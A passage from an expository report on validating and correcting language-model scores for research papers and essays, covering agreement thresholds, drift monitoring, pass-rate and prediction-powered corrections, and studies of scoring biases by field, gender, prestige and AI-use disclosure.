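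Casabianca and colleagues explain the threshold of 0.70 by noting that the machine then accounts for roughly half the variance in scores, since 0.7² is 0.49. The limit on the fall in kappa covers cases where 0.70 is too easy because two humans would agree much more closely. Williamson and colleagues set the stricter subgroup limit to find systematic differences that the overall figure hides. Another testing company, CTB, then lowered its overall limit to 0.12, reasoning that a large overall difference makes a subgroup more likely to exceed the subgroup limit.

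In practice, people have used these limits to flag problems for investigation more than to accept or reject scoring automatically. In a case study from ETS, an engine marked short answers to five social studies questions. Four of the five had a kappa below 0.70, but on three of those the engine agreed with humans slightly more than two humans agreed with each other. The fourth had a kappa of 0.50, compared with 0.85 between humans, although its overall mean difference of −0.148 was just inside the limit. ETS rejected that question, which also had a difference of 0.145 for one large ethnic group and potentially troublesome wording. On another question, ETS accepted a difference of 0.12 for one group because the group was small and a review found no fairness problem. This second decision is harder to defend, because a small group gives an imprecise estimate, so the true difference could have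 been larger.

Passing one check also doesn't guarantee passing another. Casabianca and colleagues mention a test item with a kappa of 0.86 and a mean difference of 0.01 but a PRMSE of only 0.25. Those figures can't all come from the same set of scores, because a kappa of 0.86 implies a PRMSE of at least 0.43. Different samples or rounding probably explain part of the conflict.

The rules are harder to apply to a prompted language model. ETS expects developers to document which features of an answer an engine measures and how much each one counts, but no such list exists for a language model. When that information is missing, ETS places more weight on the quality of the human scores. Its guide also assumes that an unchanged engine gives identical answers the same score. Language models often don't, so their users also need to report how much scores vary between runs.

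The thresholds also work poorly for research assessment. Two reviewers in Italy's national assessment agreed with a kappa of about 0.25, so almost no evaluator could reach 0.70 against one of them. The limit on the fall in kappa is too lenient, because it would accept an evaluator with a kappa of 0.15. PRMSE and the two baselines are more informative when experts disagree this much.

The choice of conversion can decide whether an evaluator passes. In Hong and colleagues' essay-marking system, for example, quantile matching was enough to raise kappa above the 0.70 threshold. Users should therefore choose a conversion that suits the scores' purpose before they apply the threshold.

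### Why a conversion that passes can fail later

A held-out test covers papers like those in the anchor set, scored by the same model and judged by similar experts. If the type of paper, the model or the kind of expert changes, the result may no longer apply.

The simplest case of unseen work is a paper from a new field. If the university had fitted its conversion to laboratory papers alone, the average error for those papers would have been zero, but the first qualitative papers would have been scored half a star too low.

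The harm is less obvious when the new papers span a narrower range of quality. Suppose the university uses the conversion only on papers whose raw scores vary half as much as the anchor set's. The typical error stays at 0.66, but the correlation with experts falls from 0.68 to 0.42. Giving every paper the group's average would now have a typical error of 0.73, so the evaluator improves on that method much less than it did in the anchor set. If the papers are also better than the anchors, the regression moves their converted scores towards the anchor set's average. With an expert reliability of 0.6, a department whose papers deserve an average of 3.5 would get about 3.33.

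AI-assisted writing could change the relationship between the evaluator's scores and the experts' scores. A polished abstract might raise the evaluator's score without changing the experts' opinion of the research, or experts might start to discount fluent prose. A provider can also update a model without changing its name, which can shift every score at once. The conversion multiplies any such shift by its slope, and Thelwall's equation would double it.

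Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, measured a failure of this kind and proposed a simple check for it. They fitted a conversion to a model's scores for one AI system's answers, then applied it to answers from four other systems. For each system, they tested whether the *mean residual*, the average of reference score minus converted score, was zero. The conversion held for three systems. It failed for one designed to be unhelpful, where the mean residual was −0.31, so the conversion overrated that system's answers. Their rule is to refit the conversion after a failure or stop reporting absolute scores for that system. The reference scores came from GPT-5 instead of human experts, and failures are easy to detect on a deliberately bad system, so the result supports the check more than it shows how often real conversions fail.

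Texas applied the same principle on a much larger scale in spring 2024, when it scored 9.7 million written answers and sent a random sample of about 10% to human markers who did not see the engine's scores. Staff reviewed the agreement figures every day. The contractor also refitted every scoring model to answers from the live test and rescored all the answers, even where the model fitted to earlier answers was doing well. Every question met the agency's limits on the full random sample. The agency told The Austin Chronicle in a statement that if an engine stops matching human scores, scoring pauses until the engine has been refitted, and all affected answers are rescored.

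Good average results did not prevent disputes about individual marks. In July 2025, the News-Journal's *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* reported that human rescoring had raised more than a third of the exams that Dallas schools submitted for review. Schools chose which exams to submit, presumably those they thought were scored too low, so that share is not the engine's error rate, and appeals can't replace a random sample. The Texas Education Agency's *Updated December 2025 STAAR Administration Reporting Events* announced automatic rescoring of essays when a student is within one point of the next performance level, where a small error can change the student's level.

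The Center for Assessment's *Balancing Skepticism and Utility in Machine Scoring* warns that improving a scoring engine may make results less comparable from year to year. Its evidence comes from simulations, and it calls for tests on real data.

### When to check again

The schedule below would suit a university that scores a few thousand papers a year. It assumes the same typical error of 0.66, which gives a margin of about 0.18 stars with 50 fresh papers, 0.13 with 100 and 0.09 with 200.

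| When | Check |
|---|---|
| Before first use | Full held-out test, with both baselines and results by subgroup |
| Weekly while scoring | Evaluator rescores the same 50 old papers |
| Every scoring round, and at least yearly | Experts score 100 new papers chosen at random |
| Before use in a new field or on a new type of work | Experts score 100 to 200 papers of that kind |
| After any change of model, prompt or text preparation | Evaluator rescores the anchor set; user refits the conversion and repeats the held-out test |

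The weekly check needs no expert time and can detect unannounced updates to the model. If single runs vary by 0.4 and the user averages five runs per paper, 50 papers are enough to detect a shift in raw scores of about 0.07. But rescoring old papers can't reveal a change in how people write or in what experts value, so it can't replace fresh expert scores.

The university should decide how large an average error it can accept before it tests the conversion on the fresh papers. Suppose the limit is 0.25 stars and 100 papers show an average error of 0.08, with a plausible range of −0.05 to 0.21. The whole range is within the limit, so the conversion can stay in use. If the average error were 0.20, the range would be 0.07 to 0.33. The true error could then be above or below the limit, so the university should have more papers scored. Testing only whether the average error differs significantly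 from zero would be a poor rule, because the conversion would nearly always pass on a tiny sample.

The university should also check the gap for each large subgroup, since opposite errors can cancel out, and compare the spread of the scores as well as their average. The experts' standards can also drift. Mixing 20 or 30 old papers into the new batch, without telling the experts which they are, helps to show whether this has happened. If the conversion fails, the university can add the fresh papers to the anchor set and refit, but it must hold some of them out for the new test. It should then rescore everything it has scored since the conversion last passed a check.

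## Correcting averages and pass rates

Universities often need a department's average score, or the share of its papers that reach a standard, more than they need the score of any one paper. Averaging reduces random error, because the errors partly cancel, but it doesn't reduce bias. If single scores have a random error of 0.6 stars, the average of 100 papers has a random error of 0.6/√100, or 0.06 stars. But if the evaluator scores papers 0.1 stars too high, the average will be 0.1 stars too high whether there are 100 papers or 10,000. With more than 36 papers, the bias is larger than the random error.

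Adding papers makes a biased average look more trustworthy without correcting the bias, because the usual margin of error covers only random error. In all 50 repetitions of Landesberg and Narayan's test, ordinary 95% intervals around average raw scores missed the reference average.

Fitting a conversion to an anchor set removes the overall bias for similar papers, but the count of papers that reach a given score can still be wrong and needs a separate correction. In the earlier example, regression put 11% of papers at 3.5 or higher, while experts would have put 20% there.

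### The pass-rate correction

Suppose a paper should pass if experts would give it at least 3*. An evaluator's *hit rate* is the share of papers that should pass that it does pass, and its *correct-fail rate* is the share of the other papers that it fails. Medical researchers call these rates sensitivity and specificity.

Take a hit rate of 0.9 and a correct-fail rate of 0.7, and let θ be the true pass rate. The evaluator passes 90% of the papers that deserve it and 30% of those that don't, so its observed pass rate is

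$$p = 0.9\,\theta + 0.3\,(1-\theta) = 0.3 + 0.6\,\theta$$

If it passes 48% of papers, θ is (0.48 − 0.3)/0.6, or 0.30. Counting 1,000 papers confirms this. The evaluator passes 270 of the 300 that deserve it and 210 of the other 700, which makes 480. With a hit rate *h* and a correct-fail rate *c*, the general formula is

$$\hat\theta = \frac{p + c - 1}{h + c - 1}$$

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. It applies only to groups and can't identify which 210 papers the evaluator passed by mistake.

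Without the correction, this evaluator overestimates pass rates for weak departments and underestimates them for very strong ones. It would pass 36% of papers in a department where 10% deserve to pass, and 84% where 90% do. Its wrong passes and wrong fails cancel out only when 75% of papers deserve to pass.

In practice, users have to estimate *h* and *c* from an anchor set, and errors in those estimates carry over to the result. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, a paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, adapted the correction to language models and included this uncertainty in its margin of error. Apart from small-sample adjustments, the variance is

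$$\frac{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n} + \theta^2\,\dfrac{h(1-h)}{m_{\text{pass}}} + (1-\theta)^2\,\dfrac{c(1-c)}{m_{\text{fail}}}}{(h+c-1)^2}$$

where *n* is the number of papers that only the evaluator scored, and $m_{\text{pass}}$ and $m_{\text{fail}}$ are the numbers of anchors that experts passed and failed.

Suppose experts scored 200 anchors, separate from the 1,000 papers. The evaluator passed 54 of the 60 anchors they passed and failed 98 of the 140 they failed. The corrected pass rate is 0.30, with a margin of ±0.11. If the two rates were known exactly, the margin would be ±0.05. Even if the evaluator scored a million more papers, the margin would still be about ±0.10, because most of the uncertainty comes from the anchors.

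Lee and colleagues' intervals contained the true rate about 95% of the time in simulations covering 21 true rates. They also tested the method on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two AI answers, using GPT-4.1 mini to predict the votes. The intervals for six AI models' win rates contained the true value in 95% to 99% of trials, but they were 0.18 to 0.27 wide, so they were not very informative.

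A simpler alternative is to ignore the evaluator and use only the experts' 200 decisions. These give a pass rate of 0.30 with a margin of ±0.06, much narrower than the corrected ±0.11. Lee and colleagues worked out that, if the hit rate and correct-fail rate are equal, both must exceed about 0.85 for the correction to beat a direct count with the same expert effort, even if the evaluator can score unlimited papers. None of the seven evaluators they tested on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough, though GPT-4.1 mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

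### Prediction-powered inference

*Prediction-powered inference* usually makes better use of a random anchor set. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed it from a method that survey statisticians call the difference estimator. The user averages the evaluator's scores *f* over the *N* papers without expert scores, then adds the average difference between expert scores *y* and evaluator scores on *n* anchors:

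$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(y_j - f_j)$$

Suppose a faculty has 1,100 papers and experts score 100 of them, chosen at random. The evaluator's scores average 2.90 on the other 1,000. On the 100 papers the experts scored, the experts average 2.70 and the evaluator averages 2.85, which is 0.15 higher. Subtracting that difference from 2.90 gives an estimated average of 2.75 for the faculty.

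The 95% margin of error is

$$\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{s_{y-f}^2}{n}+\frac{s_f^2}{N}}$$

where $s_{y-f}$ is the standard deviation of the differences and $s_f$ that of the evaluator's scores. With values of 0.66 and 0.61, which match the regression example, the margin is ±0.13 stars. The 100 expert scores alone would give ±0.18, and experts would have to read about 170 papers to match the smaller margin.

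The method works for any evaluator, however biased, as long as the anchors are a random sample. The scores *f* can be raw or converted, but the user should not fit the conversion to the same anchors used for the correction. Regression makes the differences average exactly zero on the anchors it was fitted to, so the correction would do nothing.

A poor evaluator can make the margin wider than using the experts alone. *PPI++* (2023) solves this problem by adjusting how much weight the evaluator gets:

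$$\hat\theta = \bar y_{\text{anchors}} + \lambda\,(\bar f_{\text{others}} - \bar f_{\text{anchors}})$$

The estimate ranges from the experts' average when λ is 0 to the original prediction-powered estimate when λ is 1. The user chooses the λ that minimises the estimated variance. The table applies each method to the pass-rate example, with 1,000 papers and 200 random anchors. In this example, the best λ is about 0.42.

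| Method | Estimated pass rate | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator alone, uncorrected | 0.48 | ±0.031 |
| Pass-rate correction | 0.30 | ±0.109 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 0.30 | ±0.070 |
| Experts' 200 decisions alone | 0.30 | ±0.064 |
| Prediction-powered inference, best λ | 0.30 | ±0.055 |

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, found the same order in human votes between Claude Opus 4 and three other models. GPT-4o mini and GPT-5.2 predicted the votes, and a random 10% served as anchors. The 90% intervals were 0.76 to 0.96 wide with the pass-rate correction, 0.35 to 0.44 with the original prediction-powered method, and 0.27 to 0.30 with the tuned version. However, each comparison had only 41 to 49 anchor votes, and applying the standard formula to those votes alone gives widths of about 0.24 to 0.26. The evaluators therefore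 seem to have added little or no precision, which is plausible because they predicted the votes poorly.

### Causal Judge Evaluation

Landesberg and Narayan's method, Causal Judge Evaluation, combines a fitted conversion with a prediction-powered correction. It has four steps:

1. Fit an isotonic regression from the evaluator's raw scores to reference scores on a small random sample. The recommended version also uses the length of each response.
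2. Average the converted scores over all items.
3. Add the average difference between reference and converted scores on the anchors. The converted score for each anchor comes from a conversion fitted without it.
4. Repeat the whole calculation on up to 2,000 random resamples of the data, refitting the conversion each time, to get the margin of error.

The main test again used GPT-5 in place of human experts. GPT-4.1 nano evaluated five AI systems' answers to 4,961 questions, and converting its scores reduced the typical error in a system's average from 0.083 to 0.023 on a scale from 0 to 1.

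Ranking improved less. Raw scores put 91% of system pairs in the right order, and the recommended conversion raised this to 94%. The paper's headline figure of 99% comes from its largest sample, with 5% of the answers given reference scores. Four of the ten pairs included the deliberately unhelpful system, which should be easy to rank last.

The margins of error matter more for anyone reporting a department's average. Intervals that treated the fitted conversion as exact contained the reference average only 15% to 52% of the time, depending on the sample. With steps 3 and 4, this rose to between 93% and 99%. When only 5% of answers had reference scores, uncertainty about the conversion accounted for about 90% of the variance in a sample of 1,000. An ordinary margin of error calculated from converted scores will therefore be far too narrow.

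In a separate test on 9,999 pairs of answers, Causal Judge Evaluation had a typical error of 0.004, compared with 0.061 for the pass-rate correction. But the pass-rate correction was more accurate when Landesberg and Narayan changed the mix of anchors. The first answer was better in about half of the test pairs. Causal Judge Evaluation underestimated the true rate by 0.14 when the first answer was better in 30% of the anchor pairs, and overestimated it by 0.14 when that share was 70%. The pass-rate correction's average error stayed below 0.007. It can remain accurate when the share of good items differs because it estimates *h* and *c* separately for good and bad items.

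Landesberg and Narayan recommend several checks before reusing a conversion. The main one is the mean residual test described in the previous section, using 50 to 200 new reference scores for each group. A stricter version divides the items into ten groups by score and tests each. The second check is whether more than 5% of raw scores fall outside the anchors' range. If so, they advise reporting rankings without absolute scores. Isotonic regression gives every score above that range the same converted value, so it can't show how far an outstanding department exceeds the anchors. The third check compares recent residuals with older ones to detect change over time.

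### When a department differs from the anchors

All three methods assume that the anchors represent the papers being assessed. The pass-rate correction assumes that *h* and *c* are the same for both sets. Prediction-powered inference assumes that the average difference between expert and evaluator scores is the same for both, and Causal Judge Evaluation assumes this after the evaluator's scores have been converted. A random sample of a university's papers meets these conditions for the university as a whole, but not necessarily for each department.

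The earlier conversion scored laboratory papers 0.1 stars too high and qualitative papers 0.4 too low. These errors cancel in the university's average, so prediction-powered inference would correctly leave that average unchanged. But if a genetics department with only laboratory papers and a nursing department with only qualitative papers both deserved 3.0, their averages would be 3.1 and 2.6.

Such differences are plausible. Thelwall and Mohammadi warn that a model may favour one department's work because of its writing style or methods. Thelwall suggests that clinical research may score lower than biology because clinical work is often conservative, aiming for robustness and benefit to society instead of obvious originality.

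A mismatch can do even more damage to a pass rate. If a department's own rates are $h_d$ and $c_d$, Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, show that the corrected pass rate will be wrong by

$$\frac{\theta\,(h_d - h) + (1-\theta)\,(c - c_d)}{h + c - 1}$$

Suppose the evaluator is stricter with the nursing papers, so that $h_d$ is 0.75 and $c_d$ is 0.85, instead of the 0.9 and 0.7 found on the anchors. If 30% of the papers deserve to pass, the evaluator passes 33%, which is nearly right. The correction changes this to (0.33 − 0.3)/0.6, or 5%.

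*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a real case of this from a comparison of two small AI models on biology questions. Gemma 3 answered correctly 5 percentage points more often than Qwen 2.5. An evaluator's raw judgements put Gemma 13 points behind, and a correction with shared anchors put it 33 points behind, with an interval from 19 to 49. The evaluator was much worse at judging Gemma's answers, for which *h* + *c* − 1 was 0.09, compared with 0.38 for Qwen's.

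Checking whether two groups' rates differ significantly isn't enough to prevent this. On mathematics questions, Fiedler found no significant difference in the evaluator's accuracy on the two models. The models' true scores were almost equal, but the shared correction still put Gemma 9 points behind, and the interval for that gap excluded zero.

The pass-rate correction can also overestimate an unusually strong department's pass rate, even if the evaluator treats equally good papers alike everywhere. At the earlier standard of 3.5, which 20% of papers reach, an evaluator whose scores correlate at 0.68 with the experts' also passes 20% of papers after quantile matching. If scores follow a bell curve, its hit rate is about 0.55 and its correct-fail rate about 0.89. In a department that averages 3.5 with the same spread, half the papers deserve to pass. The evaluator passes only 39%, and the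 correction raises this to 64%.

The correction overshoots because the evaluator recognises an outstanding paper more easily than a borderline one. The strong department has more papers far above the standard, which raises its hit rate to 0.62, and more that fall just short, which lowers its correct-fail rate to 0.83. When the share of good papers differs from that in the anchors, the pass-rate correction therefore works only if the good papers are as easy to recognise as those among the anchors.

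Correcting the whole distribution of scores should reduce this problem, since papers at the same level are more alike than papers that all pass. Lee and colleagues tried this in a simulation with six levels, 1,000 items and 200 anchors. The correction improved the estimates for every level except the highest, which had 50 items. The average estimate for that level was 43 before correction and 57 after. The correction uses the anchors to estimate how often items at each true level get each score, and with six levels there are few anchors for each estimate.

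### Anchors from each department

The safest solution is to choose random anchors within each department and correct each department's results separately. Ameur and colleagues tested this approach on partly simulated results for four AI agents. Correcting every agent with the same error rates, even when those rates were known exactly, produced biases of up to 0.245 and never gave the correct ranking in 250 trials. Using randomly chosen human checks for each agent kept the bias below 0.003.

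Such anchors take a lot of expert work. At 100 per department, thirty large departments would need 3,000 expert scores for margins of about ±0.13 stars. Without the evaluator, they would need about 5,100, so using it saves roughly two-fifths of the work. Organisers should fix the number of anchors in advance, because someone who stops as soon as the result looks decisive will often be wrong. When Ameur and colleagues recalculated ordinary 95% intervals after every item, every interval contained the true value in only 54% of runs.

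Dividing the anchors by type of work instead of by department still requires many anchors. Ameur and colleagues simulated 48 types of task and counted a type as covered if it had at least five passing and five failing anchors. With 600 anchors, the covered types accounted for only 21% of the items to be assessed, and with 4,800 they accounted for 80%.

Departments can safely share some information. In *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research*, Emmenegger, Stahler and Podimata (2026) fit the conversion to other groups' anchors, then use each group's own anchors to estimate the remaining difference. The result stays valid even if the shared conversion suits a group badly, though its margin may be wider. They prove that, with enough anchors, sharing a straight-line conversion adds nothing to the tuned prediction-powered method, so the benefit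 depends on finding a curve the departments have in common.

Li and Ignatiadis (2025), in *Prediction-Powered Adaptive Shrinkage Estimation*, also move each group's corrected average towards the evaluator's predictions, by an amount chosen to reduce the total error across all groups. This suits a university that wants its averages to be as accurate as possible overall. It is harder to justify to a department whose work the evaluator scores inaccurately, because the adjustment restores some of the bias that the department's anchors had removed.

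If some of a department's papers are unlike any that experts have scored, the university can report a range for the pass rate. Suppose these unfamiliar papers make up 20% of the department's papers, and familiar papers that deserve to pass make up another 44.5%. The pass rate is then between 44.5%, if all the unfamiliar papers fail, and 64.5%, if they all pass. In Ameur and colleagues' version of this example, the true rate was 52.5%, but extrapolating from the familiar papers gave 43.1%, which is below the range.

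## Measuring suspected biases

An organisation can correct for a bias more easily if it knows which kinds of work its evaluator scores too high or too low. A gap in average scores between two groups of papers is a reason to investigate, but it isn't yet evidence of bias, because one group's papers may be better. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues, 2026) cites an example from conference reviewing by Sharma, Joachims and Dean. Reviews written with AI help seemed lenient towards papers written with AI help, but the difference disappeared once they allowed for the papers' quality.

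### Three study designs

The most direct test compares the evaluator with experts on both groups. If $\bar g$ is a group's average converted score and $\bar y$ its average expert score, the bias towards group A relative to group B is

$$(\bar g_A - \bar y_A) - (\bar g_B - \bar y_B)$$

If the evaluator scores group A 0.3 stars above group B and the experts score it 0.1 above, the evaluator favours A by 0.2 stars. With enough papers, this comparison can show that the evaluator differs from those experts, but not why, since the groups may differ in topic, method and other ways. A real difference in quality can also look like a small bias, because regression moves both groups' converted scores towards the average.

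Without expert scores, researchers often use a regression with controls:

$$x_i = a + \gamma z_i + \delta^{\top} c_i + \text{error}$$

Here $x_i$ is a paper's raw score, $z_i$ is the suspected feature and $c_i$ is a list of other features. The coefficient γ estimates how much the raw score changes with the suspected feature among papers that are alike in the other features. Controlling for these features can rule out specific explanations, for example that newer papers score higher only because abstracts have grown longer. But none of them measures quality, so this design can't prove bias by itself. Adding expert scores as a control helps, although random error in those scores leaves part of the quality difference uncontrolled.

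An experiment changes one feature of a text and keeps the rest fixed. Any difference in score beyond the usual variation between runs must come from that change, so an experiment can prove that the feature affects the score. If the feature has no bearing on quality, as with an author's name, the experiment can also prove bias without any expert scores. Experiments are hard to run on a study's field or method, because changing either means changing the research.

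### Publication year, country, length and field

Thelwall and Kurt used the regression design for their 117,650 articles. They took equal numbers from the same journals in 2003, 2008, 2013, 2018 and 2023, hoping to keep average quality roughly constant. ChatGPT-4o mini scored each title and abstract once. Across 26 fields, average scores rose in 101 of the 104 steps from one sampled year to the next. The rise remained significant in every field after they controlled for abstract length and the first author's country.

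Publication year explained only 3.6% of the variation in scores on average, and at most 9.4% in any field. One likely reason for the effect is that the model scored articles without their publication dates, so an idea that was new in 2003 may have looked ordinary. An expert who knows the date can allow for that. But the study had no expert scores for comparison, and the journals may have improved over the 20 years.

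Articles with longer abstracts scored higher in all 26 fields, significantly in 23. Thelwall and Kurt attribute much of this to quality, since weaker journals and brief case reports tend to have short abstracts. Differences between journals can't explain all of it, because length and score still had average correlations of 0.11 to 0.25 within journals in the five fields they examined most closely.

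The evidence of bias by country is weaker. Articles with Canadian first authors scored higher in every field than those from outside the ten largest publishing countries. Most of the other large publishing countries also tended to do well, with India the main exception. English-speaking countries had no clear advantage, and differences in research funding could explain the pattern. Average scores were highest in biochemistry, neuroscience and mathematics, and lowest in veterinary science. ChatGPT's scores also correlated with citation counts in every field, at about 0.24 on average, but this isn't a sign of bias because better papers may get both higher scores and more citations.

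Thelwall and Kurt recommend dividing each score by the average for its field and year. Like any adjustment made without expert scores, this also erases real differences in quality.

### Complex writing

Kousha and Thelwall (2026), in *Which stylistic features fool ChatGPT research evaluations?*, compared scores with the style of 99,277 REF abstracts. Their main measure of complexity was the Flesch–Kincaid grade, which estimates the years of schooling needed to read a text:

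$$0.39 \times \frac{\text{words}}{\text{sentences}} + 11.8 \times \frac{\text{syllables}}{\text{words}} - 15.59$$

The ChatGPT scores were averages from GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 mini. For 500 articles in each of six health and life science fields, the study could compare them with scores for individual articles, which Thelwall had given himself. The table shows how strongly each set of scores correlated with complexity. (Two of the paper's table headings appear to be swapped, so these figures follow its text.)

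| Field | ChatGPT's scores | Thelwall's scores |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical Medicine | 0.33 | 0.12 |
| Public Health | 0.22 | 0.04 |
| Allied Health Professions | 0.29 | 0.07 |
| Psychology | 0.29 | 0.14 |
| Biological Sciences | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| Agriculture | 0.34 | 0.17 |

These correlations exaggerate the difference, because random error in one person's scores lowers their correlation with everything. Comparing the effects in stars avoids this problem. Suppose Thelwall's scores have a standard deviation of 0.9 and correlate with the evaluator's at 0.46, the best figure that Thelwall and Mohammadi found for these fields. In Clinical Medicine, an abstract one standard deviation more complex than average would then get 0.11 more stars from him. Its converted score would be 0.14 stars higher with regression and 0.30 stars higher with quantile matching.

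Regression leaves little excess because it shrinks all differences between papers, including those that come from style. By the same calculation, the excess is at most about 0.06 stars in any of the six fields. An organisation that uses quantile matching therefore has more reason to worry about style than one that uses regression. Regression doesn't improve the ranking, however, so a complex abstract will still tend to rank above a plainer one that Thelwall scored equally.

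The comparison for all 34 REF fields is harder to trust because it uses departmental averages as proxy scores. Complexity had a significant positive correlation with ChatGPT's scores in 23 fields but with departmental averages in only nine. In Clinical Medicine, the two correlations were 0.35 and 0.07. But if experts' scores for individual articles also correlated with complexity at 0.35, and the averages had the ceiling of 0.27 calculated earlier, the averages would correlate with complexity at only about 0.10. The abstract of the journal version, *Which abstract stylistic features fool ChatGPT research evaluations?* (Kousha and Thelwall, 2026), acknowledges that averaging may explain the difference in some fields. Averaging is a less convincing explanation for the six fields, including Education and Politics, where departments with more complex abstracts had significantly lower averages.

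The study didn't rewrite any abstracts, so it can't show that complex wording causes higher scores. Some research may need longer words. ChatGPT's scores rose with abstract length in 22 fields and fell in seven, including Clinical Medicine, so applying one length correction to every field would make some fields' scores less accurate.

### First-author gender

Hiding authors' names does not guarantee equal treatment, because men and women differ in the topics and methods they choose. In *Does ChatGPT score research quality differently by gender?*, Kousha and Thelwall (2026) tested this on 89,744 REF articles, 39% of which had a female first author. They gave ChatGPT only the titles and abstracts. For each field, they ranked the articles by ChatGPT score and by departmental average, then checked whether men's or women's papers ranked relatively higher by ChatGPT score.

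Men's papers did better in 23 of the 34 fields and women's in 11. The difference was significant in 13 fields, and men's papers did better in 11 of those. Most differences were small. Writing style probably doesn't explain them, since women's abstracts were more complex in 20 fields. Among single-author papers, women's did better in nine of the ten arts and humanities fields, though none of those differences was significant.

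The departmental proxy is a serious weakness because an evaluator that matched the panels exactly would appear to favour men if the panels had scored men's papers slightly higher. The same problem arose in the earlier example of genetics papers and patient studies.

There is some reason to suspect that the REF panels favoured men's papers. Kousha and Thelwall cite a 2023 study that had access to REF scores for individual articles and found that replacing them with citation-based scores slightly favoured women. Yet in Kousha and Thelwall's own study, men's papers were cited slightly more in 21 fields. These findings could both be true if the panels favoured men's papers by more than citations did. Their study is therefore a good reason to check an evaluator against individual expert scores, but it doesn't establish that ChatGPT introduced a bias.

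### Prestige and AI-use statements

Experiments are well suited to testing for bias from information attached to a paper, such as its author's university. In *Justice in Judgment*, Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues (2025) gave nine models 252 papers submitted to ICLR 2025, each with an invented author, and changed one detail about the author at a time. Every model favoured highly ranked universities. GPT-4o mini rated a paper higher with the stronger university in about 15% of comparisons and with the weaker one in 6% or 7%, and the rest were ties. Senior authors and those with 100 leading publications also tended to get higher ratings. Male and female names had a smaller effect, and the direction of the effect varied between models.

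Finer scores revealed preferences that whole numbers had hidden. For accepted papers, Ministral 8B's whole-number ratings favoured the stronger university in 4.3% of comparisons and the weaker in 1.5%. When the researchers weighted the ratings by token probabilities, these shares rose to 69% and 27%. The shares count even a 0.01 difference as favouring one university, so they show the direction of the preference but not its size.

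In *Prestige over merit*, Howell, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured the size of such biases by collecting 402,500 responses from GPT-4o mini about ten published papers, which they attributed to invented authors at four American universities. Attributing a paper to a low-prestige university lowered the model's quality scores by 1.0% when the model acted as editor and by 0.6% when it acted as reviewer. It also raised the share of recommendations to reject from 6.7% to 7.2%. Effects of gender and race were 0.3% or less on average, though women fared worse relative to men at the low-prestige universities. The responses cover only ten papers, all good enough for a leading journal, so they provide little evidence about borderline work.

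Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, found no effect of affiliation in two other models, using 165 papers submitted to ICLR 2026. Average scores under prestigious and modest affiliations differed by only 0.06 points in one model and 0.05 in the other, on a ten-point scale. But the models hardly distinguished between papers. When they read only the text, their average scores for clear rejects, borderline papers and clear accepts all fell between 7.0 and 7.2, while human averages ranged from 3.4 to 6.8. Stretching the models' scores to the human range would also stretch any bias, so these small differences may not be negligible.

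The models in these three studies are now old. Leysen and colleagues tested newer ones in October and November 2026, using 150 papers submitted to ICLR 2027. The conference requires authors to state how they used AI, and the researchers replaced only that statement. Five language models and Jev, a system that returns a probability for each possible rating, produced 23,652 reviews in total.

Statements about help with writing, code or research made no significant difference. But when told that an AI agent had planned and run the experiments under the authors' review, three of the six reviewers gave significantly lower ratings than when told that the authors had used no AI. The researchers then simulated a conference that accepted the top-rated 27.4% of papers, and added the AI-agent disclosure to one accepted paper at a time. The last column of the table shows how many accepted papers would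 be rejected because of the disclosure, beyond those rejected through ordinary variation between reviews.

| Reviewer | Average change on a 0–10 scale | Extra rejections among accepted papers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, rating only | −0.19 | 18 percentage points |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, after writing a review | −0.13 | 10 points (not significant) |
| Gemini 4 Argon, rating only | −0.48 | 16 points |
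| Gemini 4 Argon, after writing a review | −0.32 | 8 points |
| Jev, most likely rating | −0.11 | 13 points |
| Jev, average weighted by probability | −0.44 | 77 points |

The average penalty is a poor guide to the number of rejections. Argon's penalty was more than twice Sonnet's when both gave only a rating, but it led to slightly fewer extra rejections. Jev's two rows come from the same reviews. Its weighted average fell for 144 of the 150 papers, and many accepted papers were just above the cut-off, so a small drop caused most of them to be rejected. Averaging repeated scores or weighting them by token probabilities usually improves a ranking, but it also makes a small, consistent bias more likely to change a decision.

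The experiment by Leysen and colleagues shows that the statement caused the drop in the rating. The drop could be justified, because a reviewer has good reason to doubt experiments run by an AI agent, but Leysen and colleagues reply that these reviewers lowered the rating without checking the code or data. The study didn't test how experts would react to the same statement, so it can't show whether the drop is a bias relative to experts.

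Organisations can avoid most of these effects by removing names, affiliations and AI-use statements before scoring. Authors can still disclose their use of AI to the organisation. Howell and colleagues prefer removing this information to instructing the model to be fair, because such instructions have had superficial or unstable effects in other studies.

However, removing names does not fully solve the problem. *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* (Gloire and Mitra, 2026) found that models could narrow down the likely author from five candidates using only a title and abstract. GPT-4o mini initially identified who wrote six of the ten papers used by Howell and colleagues, who had to alter titles and abstracts to prevent this. Doing the same for thousands of papers would take a lot of work and could change their scores.

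### Language background in essay marking

Hiding a writer's identity is harder still when the text itself reflects it. *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (Gayed, 2026) used a version of Gemma 3 27B trained on human-marked essays to score 12,100 essays from the TOEFL English test. Human marks were available only as low, medium or high. Within each band, essays by speakers of German, French, Italian or Spanish scored higher on average than those by speakers of Chinese, Japanese or Korean. The gaps were 0.21 points in the low band, 0.33 in the medium and 0.30 in the high, on a five-point scale.

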